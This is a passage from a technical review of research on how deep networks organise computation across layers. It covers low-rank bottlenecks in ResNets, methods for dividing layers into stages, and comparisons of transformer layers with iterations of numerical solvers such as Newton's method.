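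The trained networks recovered the true rank. In the middle layers, the cost of identity approached 5 and the kinetic energy approached zero. Both were large near the input and output, where the weight matrices also had higher rank. As the effective depth grew, the estimates of c approached 5 from below and the smallest cost of identity approached 5 from above, as the theory requires. The conserved quantity varied much less across layers than the two energies. Its stabilised version was least accurate in the first layers, where the kinetic energy is greatest and the error bound is loosest.

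Part of this agreement follows from the conservation law, which makes kinetic energy rise and fall with the excess cost whenever training has fully converged. Seeing the two move together therefore mainly confirms that the networks had converged. To reach convergence, Jacot and Kaiser trained for about 20,000 passes through the data with one optimiser and 10,000 more with another. The recovered dimension is more informative, but it isn't exact in general, because the number of dimensions kept in the bottleneck could vary by one or two across their experiments.

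Even in theory, the bottleneck's dimension may not match the number of variables in the task. A network can fit any finite training set through a single dimension by projecting the inputs onto a line without overlaps and then bending the line through the required outputs. Jacot's 2022 paper shows that at extreme depths, the network that fits the data with the smallest parameter norm approximates such a solution, even when the true rank is higher. More data makes such a fit harder, and Jacot's later experiments never produced a network that fitted its data with too low a rank, though they often produced ranks that were too high.

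### From 30 to 6 to 3 to 30

In a second experiment, the target was closer to an algorithm with several steps. It was a composition of three random ResNets that mapped 30 dimensions to 6, then to 3, then back to 30. Jacot and Kaiser set the effective depth to 3 and varied the number of layers. In the 18-layer network whose weights they plotted, the rank stayed at an intermediate level around p = 0.3 and reached 3 around p = 0.7. They tentatively suggest that the intermediate level reflects the 6 dimensions of the first ResNet's output.

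The speed law helps explain why an intermediate level might be visible at low effective depth. With a bottleneck of 3 and an effective depth of 3, a layer of dimension 6 moves at speed 3√3, or about 5.2, so it would cover a distance of 1 in about a fifth of the depth. At an effective depth of 20, the speed would be about 35, and the same distance would take 3% of the depth, which is less than one layer of an 18-layer network. The intermediate level should therefore fade as effective depth rises. Jacot and Kaiser did not report a comparison across effective depths, and they did not check whether the activations at p = 0.3 contained the six intermediate values.

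These positions are shares of depth, not layer numbers, which matters because this network's step sizes were set during training. Equal steps waste layers on the slow middle and may be too coarse for the fast ends. Jacot and Kaiser also tried an "irregular" scheme, with short steps near both ends and long ones in the middle, and an "adaptive" one that adjusts the steps during training until every layer makes about the same relative change. For example, if two equal steps produce relative changes of 0.4 and 0.1, the adaptive rule resets the steps to 20% and 80% of their combined length. If the speeds stay the same, each layer then makes a change of 0.16. Both schemes gave slightly but consistently lower test error than equal steps. The adaptive one added about 2% to training time in some experiments.

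With adaptive steps, a plot of relative update size against layer number is flat by design. The difference between fast and slow parts appears in the step lengths instead, and the low-dimensional plateau takes up fewer layers. Two networks can therefore perform the same computation, with activations that follow the same path, and still produce very different curves when plotted layer by layer.

### Ordinary residual networks

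Most networks in use have no leak, and without one the argument about copying fails. Jacot and Kaiser partly extend the argument to ordinary networks. If there are no biases, a leaky network and an ordinary one can have identical weights, with activations that differ only by a factor that grows to e^L̃ at the output. An ordinary ResNet therefore behaves like a leaky one of effective depth 10 if its outputs are about 22,000 times larger. Classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss keep increasing their outputs, so their effective depth should rise during training, but slowly, because each additional unit of depth requires outputs 2.7 times larger.

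Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, found another source of the preference for low dimension, in the linear maps that connect a ResNet to its input and output. Blocks can copy for free, but these maps still have to carry every direction in and out. In a linear network of infinite depth with two weight matrices per block, a direction that the network must multiply by s adds

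λ(1 + log(s/λ)) if s > λ, and s otherwise,

to the penalty, where λ now sets the price of weights in the blocks relative to those in the end maps. With λ = 0.01, directions with s = 1 and s = 10 cost 0.056 and 0.079, so the penalty comes close to counting directions. With λ above 10 they cost 1 and 10, and the count no longer matters. Boix-Adsera extends the preference for low rank to nonlinear ResNets, but only for suitable settings of this kind.

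A preference for low rank doesn't by itself imply the speed law. In the minimum-norm linear network that Boix-Adsera constructs, the input map removes the unwanted directions at once, and every block then stretches the remaining ones by the same factor, so dimension and speed are both constant across the blocks. The leaky theory, for its part, doesn't explain the high-dimensional phase inside language models, because it predicts high dimension at the ends, where the input and output impose it.

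These results all describe networks with the smallest weights that fit the data, or local minima of the penalised loss. A large model trained with early stopping or weak weight decay may be far from such a minimum. The speed law gives a reason to expect the two curves to change together and identifies the conditions under which they should.

### Room for several rounds

A single low-dimensional plateau is not enough to show that a network computes in a sequence of rounds. Jacot and Kaiser report that they have never seen a fast jump in the middle of a network, though they can't rule one out in theory. In their first experiment, the network compresses its representation to a low dimension, holds it there, and then expands it. A two-step algorithm would produce this pattern, but so could one with many rounds that all work at the same low dimension.

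The main term of the penalty also doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The rank of a composition is at most the rank of its narrowest part, so ten more rounds of the same width don't increase it. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) studies a different measure of a ResNet's complexity, a weighted sum of the absolute values of its weights. This measure roughly adds when one function feeds into another, and it tracks the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the network's function, up to roughly squaring. It could reflect extra rounds, but it is a single number for the whole network and doesn't show which layers contain them.

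Success on a task with several parts doesn't show that a network carries them out one after another. In *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024) trained networks on composed functions that map 15 dimensions to 3 and then to 20. With more data, error fell faster for deep networks than for shallow ones or for kernel methods, which use a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. This supports the idea that deep networks exploit a low-dimensional intermediate step, but test error doesn't show what any given layer represents.

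Adding the eight numbers in pairs leaves ranks of 4, 2 and 1, but a single weight matrix can add them all at once. A leaky network under weight decay therefore doesn't need to form the partial sums. It would keep the total while everything else leaked away, so its rank would fall once, from 8 to 1. A multi-round algorithm can leave several plateaus only if the network can't easily skip the intermediate results. Taking the larger of each pair is a better candidate than adding, because it isn't linear.

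Even then, the rounds need enough work at each dimension to take up a visible share of the depth. With an effective depth of 10 and a final dimension of 1, layers of dimension 4 and 2 move at speeds of about 17 and 10, so they would have to cover distances of 3.5 and 2 to fill a fifth of the depth each. At an effective depth of 50, those distances would be 17 and 10. The plateaus at dimensions 4 and 2 would be flat in dimension but fast, so only the last plateau, at dimension 1, would also appear as a stretch of small updates in the update curve.

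Several slow plateaus would appear only if the algorithm instead returned to the same lowest dimension after every round. A numerical solver could do this by holding k numbers, expanding them into a larger workspace to compute the next iterate, and contracting the result back to k. Dimension and speed would then peak together once per round. The length of each plateau would depend on how much the k numbers changed within it, since all layers of equal cost move at the same speed. Jacot's 2023 proof for fully connected networks allows several bottlenecks of this kind. But a solver that needs no extra workspace would stay at dimension k, so its ten or twenty rounds would form one long slow plateau, much like that of a network that only holds its k numbers until the output.

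## Turning layer-by-layer curves into stage boundaries

A depth profile shows rises, falls and plateaus, but a researcher has to choose the rule that turns them into stage boundaries. Most rules return boundaries for any network, including one whose layers all do the same kind of work. To interpret the boundaries, a researcher therefore needs to know where the rule would put them in such a network, and whether the stages it finds in the network being studied pass a test that doesn't depend on the same curve.

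### Thresholds and breakpoints

The simplest rule is a threshold. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B the same reasoning problems in several languages. In the middle layers, activations were more similar for the same problem in any two languages than for different problems in one language. Near the output, the similarity between languages fell and the similarity between problems rose. Shao and colleagues concluded that the early layers turn text into concepts, the middle layers reason with them, and the last layers turn the result back into text. They then labelled some of the reasoning layers "idle" because their activations had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the previous layer's.

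Stream growth alone can push the similarity above this threshold. In the null case of equal, perpendicular updates, the similarity passes 0.95 at the tenth block and stays above it, so every later block would count as idle. Comparing each layer with the null value at the same depth would be fairer than using a fixed cut-off.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, instead fitted breakpoints to a curve of similarity between neighbouring layers. For each layer, they trained a linear map, called a lens, that adjusts the activation so that the model's own final read-out approximates its final prediction. They then compared the subspaces formed by the directions to which neighbouring layers' lenses respond most strongly. In eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the similarity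 rose, levelled off and fell.

The first breakpoint is the layer where the smoothed curve lies farthest from a straight line drawn from its first point to its midpoint. The second is found the same way, using a line from the midpoint to the end. On average, the three resulting phases took up 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth.

This rule places one boundary in each half of any curve, even a smooth one. For example, if the curve is an arch with height 4x(1 − x) at relative depth x, the straight line from its start to its midpoint has height 2x. The arch rises above this line by 2x − 4x², which is greatest at x = 1/4. By symmetry, the other boundary falls at x = 3/4. A network that changed gradually throughout could therefore show phases covering 25%, 50% and 25% of its depth, which is not far from the measured averages.

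How the boundaries move as models get deeper is better evidence. If the arch simply stretched, each extra layer would shift the two boundaries by 0.25 and 0.75 layers, respectively.

| Shift per extra layer | Stretching arch | Qwen2.5 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First boundary | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Second boundary | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

As depth increases, the second boundary stays at a nearly constant distance from the output, which a stretching arch can't explain. The first boundary moves slowly with depth in Qwen2.5, but in OLMo 2 it moves just as it would if the arch were stretching. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that extra depth mostly lengthens the middle phase and barely lengthens the first and last. Their data support this better for the last phase than for the first, and each slope is estimated from only a few models.

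### Cutting a similarity matrix

A similarity matrix compares every pair of layers, not just neighbours. Jacobs and colleagues used the cosine between a token's activations at two layers, averaged over tokens. A common alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), tabulates the dot products between the centred activations of every pair of inputs at each layer, then takes the cosine between two layers' tables. A layer that only rotated the activations would leave the table unchanged, so CKA would stay at 1 while the token cosine fell. A boundary in a cosine matrix can therefore mean that the same content is encoded in different directions.

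Max-cut, the partitioning algorithm of Jacobs and colleagues, keeps the layers in order and scores a segment from layer i to layer j, with n = j − i + 1 layers, by the mean of all the matrix entries between them:

g(i, j) = (1/n²) Σ S(p, q), summing over p and q from i to j.

The best partition is the one with the highest total score. Here is a made-up matrix for six layers.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
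|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Layers 1 to 3 contribute three ones from the diagonal and the values 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 twice each, so their score is 7.4/9 = 0.82. There are five ways to divide the network into two segments.

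| Cut after layer | Score of first segment | Score of second segment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.69 |

Making layer 1 its own segment gives the highest total, because a single layer always has the maximum score of 1. The algorithm therefore includes a minimum segment length. With a minimum of two layers, the cut after layer 3 gives the highest total, but the algorithm can no longer find a one-layer stage. Lad and colleagues argue that the first layer of a language model is an extension of the embedding, which would make it a one-layer stage.

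For more than two segments, the algorithm builds on shorter solutions. If B(t, j) is the best total for dividing the first j layers into t segments, then

B(t, j) = max over i of [B(t − 1, i) + g(i + 1, j)].

In the example, B(1, 3) = 0.82 and g(4, 6) = 0.93 add up to B(2, 6) = 1.76. The algorithm stores the i that gave each maximum, then traces the boundaries back from the last layer.

The researcher has to choose the number of segments, because splitting the network into single layers always gives the highest possible total score. The highest-scoring cut also doesn't prove that a boundary exists. In the null case with 12 layers, every cut that leaves at least two layers on each side scores between 1.71 and 1.74, and the best one comes after layer 10.

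### Two blocks in place of twelve layers

Jacobs and colleagues applied the algorithm to the 12-layer base version of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. With two segments, the algorithm cut after layer 7. With three, it kept that cut and added one after layer 10, and with four, it kept both and added one after layer 4. The boundary after layer 7 is not where stream growth would produce one.

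They then asked whether the layers of a segment do the same work. They trained a surrogate, called a Raptor, with one block per segment, and applied each block as many times in a row as its segment has layers. With two segments, the first block runs seven times and the second runs five times. The surrogate has to reproduce DINOv2's activations after every layer, not just the output. The researchers first trained each block separately on its own segment, using DINOv2's true activations as input for part of the training. They then connected the blocks and trained them together, using the blocks' own outputs as input. Training on these outputs mattered a lot, because a three-block surrogate that had received only true activations as input during training reached 3.9% accuracy.

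| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, 2 blocks | 81.2 | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Surrogate, 3 blocks | 83.0 | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Surrogate, 4 blocks | 83.2 | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, small | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, base (the original) | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |

These results all come from linear probes on the final activations. A surrogate with two reused blocks recovers 96% of the original model's classification accuracy, and one with three recovers 98%. The surrogates do worse at labelling every pixel and estimating distances, where even the one with four blocks falls short of the small DINOv2. Both tasks need detail from each part of the image, and the surrogates seem to reproduce that detail less faithfully.

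Each block also receives the number of the layer it is imitating, which rescales its outputs, so it doesn't compute the same function every time. This rescaling can't account for most of the result, because when Jacobs and colleagues added it to the three-block surrogate during development, accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 75.2%. A more serious objection is that one block might contain several computations and choose between them based on the activation it receives. The surrogate shows that a short program can replace twelve different layers, but the original layers may divide the computation differently.

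Jacobs and colleagues also found that surrogates reproduce the activations of untrained vision transformers even better than those of trained ones. Good reconstruction therefore comes partly from the residual architecture. It is harder to explain this way why the surrogates preserve classification accuracy, because that requires information DINOv2 learned in training.

In a separate test, Jacobs and colleagues replaced one, two or three of DINOv2's layers with copies of its other layers. Accuracy held up when the replacement came from the same segment and collapsed when it came from a different one. This is more direct evidence that the layers within a segment are interchangeable, but the distance between layers may explain part of the result. In the two-segment partition, two layers from the same segment are on average about 2.5 layers apart, while two from different segments are 6 apart.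 Replacing layer 7 with layer 6 and then with layer 8 would test the boundary more strictly, since both are one layer away.

Max-cut appears to have a modest advantage over random partitions. Jacobs and colleagues compared them on a 12-layer vision transformer with 90.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Surrogates with max-cut segments were often more than one standard deviation more accurate than surrogates with random ones. This result is still compatible with other partitions working about as well, as one would expect if the layers changed gradually.

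Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, report gradual change in a larger DINOv2. They took each image's nearest neighbour at one layer and looked up its rank among the image's neighbours at another layer. The difference from an early or late layer grew in proportion to the number of layers in between, with a broader zone of similarity around the middle. In ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the difference from a middle layer was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7, on a scale where 1 means unrelated neighbours. A threshold on such a jagged curve could produce several boundaries in a row.

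Training conditions also affect how similar the layers become. Jacobs and colleagues trained vision transformers with stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training. As the skipping probability rose, the layers became more similar, plausibly because a layer whose neighbours may be missing has to accept inputs from several depths. A three-block surrogate also reproduced the activations better, and both the original networks and the surrogates became more accurate. These results exclude networks with skipping probabilities of 0.7 and above, where training went wrong. When a network began to overfit its training images, the surrogate reproduced its activations less well.

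### Three phases or four in language models

Lad and colleagues derived their four stages for language models from more than one curve. In their layer deletion and swapping tests, the models kept 72% to 95% of their top predictions, except after interventions near the two ends. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, which suggests that their order matters less than their presence. These tests alone would give three regions: a sensitive start, a robust middle and a more sensitive end.

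The fourth stage comes from dividing the robust middle. A linear probe for whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences worked best in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. These predictions became more certain from about the midpoint. "Prediction neurons", MLP neurons whose outputs raise the probability of particular tokens, also appeared around there. They were most common at about 85% of the depth, after which "suppression neurons", which lower the probability of particular tokens, outnumbered them. Lad and colleagues place their last stage there. They also found that running a group of five layers twice anywhere in the second half made the final prediction more certain, which supports the idea of sharpening but doesn't show where it begins. The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls the last stage "residual calibration"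 instead of "residual sharpening" and presents the four stages as a hypothesis.

Lombardo and colleagues interpret their three phases as introducing candidate tokens, promoting one of them, and writing it in a form that the final read-out can use. The effective rank of the activations rose during the first phase and then stayed roughly level. The effective rank of the updates was highest in the middle phase in all eight models and fell in the last phase in seven, while the length of the updates grew up to tenfold. So only the updates become low-dimensional near the output. Jacobs and colleagues found a similar drop in the largest DINOv2, where the stable rank and effective rank of the updates fell to about six in the final segment.

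Lombardo and colleagues also measured the absolute value of the cosine between each update and the residual stream, which was lowest in the middle phase in seven models. Because the absolute value drops the sign, the same dip could appear if updates switched from erasing what is in the residual stream to strengthening it, as Csordás and colleagues found in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for all three phases is correlational.

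*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) uses a formula, not the data, to set the boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The models therefore agree on where the phases begin because of the formula. In GPT-2, the cosine between neighbouring layers was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. In untrained models it stayed above 0.92, so training does seem to produce a pattern in which the cosine starts low, rises and then falls somewhat. The numbers call for some caution, since one figure caption in the paper refers to "mock data".

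| Study | What it compares across layers | How it sets boundaries | Stages | Boundaries (share of depth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Effects of deletion, attention, logit lens, neuron types | By judgement, from several curves | 4 | After the early layers, about 50%, about 85–90% |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Subspaces that the lenses read | Greatest distance from a line, once in each half | 3 | 20% and 79% on average |
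| Pandey and colleagues | Activations of neighbouring layers | Fixed in advance | 3 | 25% and 75% |

The counts differ mainly because the methods allow different answers. Lad and colleagues put a boundary at the midpoint, but Lombardo and colleagues could not have found one there, because both of their straight lines end on the curve at that point and the distance between line and curve is zero. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who used the massive activation behind compression valleys as their marker, also have three phases, with boundaries at 20% and 85%.

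The choice of read-out may explain part of the disagreement about the midpoint. In the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models, the trained lens's top candidate matched the model's final token at 20% to 35% of positions during the first phase and at about 56% during the middle one. The logit lens matched it at only 3% to 10% of positions in the middle phase. Information about the next token therefore seems to build up well before the final read-out can detect it. A boundary based on the logit lens may mark where the prediction changes format, possibly many layers after it began to form. A boundary based on a trained lens may instead fall too early, because the lens can do some of the predicting itself, especially for common word pairs.

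### Blocks made by a few images

A handful of inputs can also produce segments in a similarity matrix. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied very deep or wide ResNets in which many consecutive layers had a CKA close to 1. They found that a few images produced activation vectors with much larger norms than the rest. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but different random initial weights. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly.

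When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of images with the most influence, the high-similarity blocks disappeared in all three networks they tested. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough.

For example, suppose two layers each give half of 100 images the value 1 along one direction and the other half −1, and the two splits are unrelated. The CKA between the layers is 0. Now add one image whose activation is 20 times as long and lies along a second direction in both layers. CKA rises to 0.94, although the layers' splits of the original 100 images are still unrelated.

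The blocks reflected a real similarity between layers, which all passed on the same signal about background colour. But Nguyen and colleagues could remove the blocks by penalising the dominant direction during training, without harming accuracy on new images. Randomly changing the colours of the training images also weakened the blocks. A block of this kind is therefore poor evidence that its layers share a task the network needs.

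Jacobs and colleagues' matrices avoid this problem because a cosine gives every token the same weight, regardless of the length of its activation vector. But if 90% of the squared length of every activation lies along one fixed direction, the uncentred cosine similarity between two layers is 0.9 even when their other components are unrelated. Lad and colleagues also saw blocks of similar layers in language models, using CKA on the last token of each text. Using only the last token leaves out massive activations at the first token, but a few unusual texts could still dominate the result. Recomputing the matrix without the longest vectors, and again after subtracting the mean, would test for both problems.

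### An effective depth below two

The effective depth of Gahtan and colleagues also comes from a similarity matrix. For a network with L layers, it is

L / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)], summing over k from 1 to L − 1,

where ρ(k) is the average CKA of layers that are k apart. Since L − k pairs of layers have that distance, the formula amounts to one divided by the mean of the whole matrix. If the entries of the six-layer example were CKA values, its mean of 0.69 would give an effective depth of 1.45. Two equal groups of layers, identical within each group and unrelated between them, would score exactly 2. Any similarity between the groups lowers the score, so the effective depth doesn't count stages, even in a network with clear boundaries.

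In the language models with at least 7 billion parameters, effective depth was mostly 3% to 5% of the number of layers. Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers are unused, since even the null case scores below 2. Random weights also give values about as low as trained ones, with a difference of at most 1.8 percentage points across nine models. In Llama-3.1-8B, training raised the value from 3.5% to 4.6%.

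Long vectors also affect this measure. At the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's vector reaches 310 times the typical length. With the usual average over tokens, the model's effective depth is 24% below the value for perpendicular updates. When Gahtan and colleagues used only the second token, it was 41% below.

Pruning gives a more direct measure of how many layers a model can do without. Gahtan and colleagues cite studies that removed 25% to 50% of a model's layers with little loss in performance on the tasks they tested. A naive reading of effective depth would suggest that far more of the layers, 95%, could be removed.

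## Matching layers to the iterations of a numerical solver

The similarity matrices used to find stage boundaries compare a network's layers with one another. The same kind of matrix can be used to test what the layers compute if it instead compares them with the successive iterates of a known algorithm.

To match layers to iterations, a researcher runs the candidate algorithm on the network's own inputs and records its answer after each iteration, called an iterate. A linear probe at each layer converts the activation into an answer of the same kind. The researcher then scores how well each layer's answer matches each iterate and marks the best match for each layer. If the layers follow the algorithm, the marks move to later iterates in deeper layers.

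The slope of the path is the number of rounds per layer. A slope of 3 means each layer does the work of three rounds, and a slope of one third means each round takes three layers. If the path bends upwards, each further layer matches more rounds than the one before, so the network converges faster than the candidate. Once both have reached the final answer, every late layer resembles every late iterate, so the path is no longer informative.

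### Regression inside a prompt

The best-studied test case is in-context linear regression. A transformer receives example pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), ..., then a new x, and has to predict the matching y. Within each prompt, y = w·x for a hidden vector w. Because w changes from prompt to prompt, the network can't store it in its weights and has to compute w, or something equivalent, during the forward pass.

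Let X be the matrix with the example inputs as rows, y the vector of their outputs, and S = XᵀX. If S is invertible, the least-squares solution is w = S⁻¹Xᵀy. Gradient descent approaches it by repeating

w ← w − η(Sw − Xᵀy),

where η is the step size. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s, every step multiplies the error by the same factor, 1 − ηs. Newton's method instead improves an approximate inverse M of S, which gives w = MXᵀy:

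M ← 2M − MSM.

The error of the inverse is E = I − MS. Inserting the new M gives I − 2MS + MSMS, which is E². Newton's method therefore squares the error in each round.

| Newton rounds | Error | Gradient steps needed if each halves the error | Gradient steps needed if each removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 4 | 27 |
| 3 | 0.0039 | 8 | 53 |
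| 4 | 0.000015 | 16 | 106 |

If gradient descent starts from an error of 1 and halves it at each step, the error after n steps is 0.5ⁿ. A Newton round squares the error, giving 0.5²ⁿ, which gradient descent takes 2n steps to reach. Matching each further Newton round therefore takes about twice as many gradient steps, whatever constant factor gradient descent reduces the error by, so the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

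Squaring the error barely reduces it while it is close to 1. An error of 0.99 is still 0.53 after six rounds, but three more bring it down to 0.006. Such errors occur along directions in which the examples vary little. How many rounds pass before the error falls quickly depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of S to the smallest. The number of rounds Newton's method needs grows with log κ, while the number of gradient steps grows with κ.

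### Three Newton iterations per layer

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, applied this procedure to a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained from scratch on prompts of up to 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs. Their main score, the similarity of errors, was the cosine between two lists of prediction errors, averaged over prompts. One list held a layer's errors after one example, after two, and so on, and the other held an iterate's errors at the same points.

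| Layer | Best-matching Newton iteration | Similarity of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.929 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.923 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.927 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.954 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.980 |
| 8 | 16 to 19 | 0.988 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.993 |
| 12 | 21 | 0.994 |

From layer 3 to layer 9, the best-matching iteration of Newton's method advances by 18, or three per layer. It then stops advancing because both the network and Newton's method have practically reached the least-squares solution.

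The path for gradient descent bends upwards. Layer 6 best matched about 50 steps and layer 7 about 200. Layer 8 matched anywhere from 400 to 1,000 steps equally well, with a similarity of 0.982. That is almost as high as layer 8's best score against Newton's method, so the evidence for a faster algorithm comes almost entirely from the shape of the path rather than the scores. Conjugate gradient, a faster relative of gradient descent, also needed more and more steps per layer. It took 2 steps to match layer 4, about 7 for layer 6 and at least 24 for layer 8.

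Fu and colleagues also made the problem harder by giving the inputs 100 times more variance in half of the directions than in the other half. Gradient descent then took 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer's performance still matched that of 21 Newton iterations.

Similar errors are weak evidence that an early layer matches a solver iteration. Layers 1 and 2 had an error similarity of 0.92 with the first Newton iteration. But Fu and colleagues also computed a second score by fitting a weight vector to each layer's predictions on many new inputs and comparing it with the Newton iterates. For layers 1 and 2, this vector had a cosine of about zero with every iterate. The errors probably agreed because both predictors still answered close to zero, so both sets of errors were roughly the true values with the sign reversed. From layer 3 onwards, the two scores matched layers to iterations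 in much the same way.

### Other algorithms on the same path

Fu and colleagues concluded only that the network approximates some second-order method, one that uses curvature as well as slope, and did not claim that it runs Newton's method specifically. The iterations of BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients, also matched the layers along a straight path, from layer 6 to layer 11.

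Even the slope of 3 can be interpreted in more than one way. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, describe a family of iterations that raise the error to the n-th power in each round. Newton's method is the case n = 2. Three squarings raise the error to the eighth power, so three Newton rounds give exactly the same iterate as one round with n = 8, and comparing predictions between layers could not distinguish them.

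Giannou and colleagues trained simpler transformers with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that normalises attention weights. Their predictions fell between those of Newton's method (n = 2) and the third-order method (n = 3). A linear attention layer multiplies three copies of its input together, so it can at most triple the highest power of the data matrix, giving powers of up to 3, 9 and 27 after one, two and three layers. After the same numbers of iterations, Newton's method reaches 3, 7 and 15, and the third-order method reaches 5, 17 and 53.

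A proof that a transformer can run an algorithm doesn't show that training finds the same solution. Fu and colleagues constructed a transformer that performs one Newton iteration per layer and uses eight more layers for setup and readout. With 12 layers, this design would complete four iterations, but the trained 12-layer network matches 21 iterations, so it must work differently.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, repeated the comparison on a nonlinear regression task with five classical solvers. Deeper layers matched later iterates of all five, and the similarity scores in the last layers were nearly equal because the solvers all converge to the same solution. Yan and colleagues conclude that similarity is evidence of gradual refinement but isn't enough to identify the algorithm.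 They also proved that a transformer can approximate one of the five solvers, but they don't claim that the trained networks use it.

Their controls show that the read-outs didn't cause the refinement. When they trained read-outs on a network with random weights, the similarity of the implied weights stayed near zero at every layer. Applying the trained network's own final read-out to earlier layers showed the same refinement, but with more noise. They also compared the network with the exact solution for a different kernel (the function that defines how similar two inputs are). The network's similarity to that solution rose at first and then declined in the later layers, while its similarity to the correct solution kept increasing.

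Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested whether transformers have two properties of real solvers, high precision and generality. On small regression problems, deeper transformers at first improved faster than gradient descent, as Fu and colleagues had found. But their squared error levelled off near 10⁻⁸, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers, while gradient descent reached about 10⁻¹⁴.

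The test of generality is stronger evidence against a match. If a solver of this kind starts from zero, multiplying the outputs by 10 multiplies its errors by 10 and its squared error by 100. In a 12-layer transformer, the squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸. Liu and colleagues also proved that a single layer of softmax attention can't multiply numbers exactly, which both gradient descent and Newton's method require. The trained network may still approximate a solver's iterations, but only within the range of its training data.

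A network may learn a different algorithm from the one it was trained to imitate. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses a single transformer layer trained to imitate gradient descent on a classification task. The trained layer instead performs a step of normalised gradient descent, which rescales the gradient before using it.

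### Filling in a masked matrix

Reading the update from the weights doesn't require a list of candidate algorithms. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) read it from the weights of linear-attention transformers without MLPs. The input was a matrix of four blocks, with A and C above B and D. The researchers set D to zero, and the network had to fill it in. In the special case of regression, the columns of A are example inputs, B holds their outputs, C is the new input and D is the answer.

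The researchers found that one attention head per layer was enough. They then set small weights to zero and merged similar ones, checking that the network still performed as well. What remained were nearly diagonal matrices described by three numbers per layer. Multiplying them out gives the update

A ← A − ηρ AAᵀA
B ← B − ηρ BAᵀA
C ← C − γρ AAᵀC
D ← D − γρ BAᵀC,

where every right-hand side uses the old blocks. Here ρ is 1/‖A‖², and ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. The constants η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9 are the same in all layers. The trained weights can't compute ρ afresh for each input, so they use a value suited to the largest matrices in a typical training batch. Lutz and colleagues suspect that this is why the training loss occasionally jumped, since an unusually large matrix could stop the update from converging.

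Suppose that B = WA for some unknown matrix W. The first two lines preserve this relation because they multiply A and B on the right by the same matrix. D therefore changes by W times the change in C. As C shrinks towards zero, D approaches −W times the original C, so the network arrives at the missing block, with its sign reversed, without having to compute W.

The first line makes C shrink quickly in every direction by bringing the singular values of A closer together. For example, if the singular values are 1 and 0.1 and η is 1/3, the value in the paper's convergence proof, their ratio goes from 10 to 6.7, 4.5, 3.0, 2.1, 1.5, 1.18, 1.04 and 1.002. The ratio falls by about a third per layer at first. Once it is near 1, each layer roughly squares its distance from 1, as in Newton's method. With the right constants, and with A rescaled in each round, the first line is the Newton–Schulz iteration,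 a classical variant of Newton's method for matrices.

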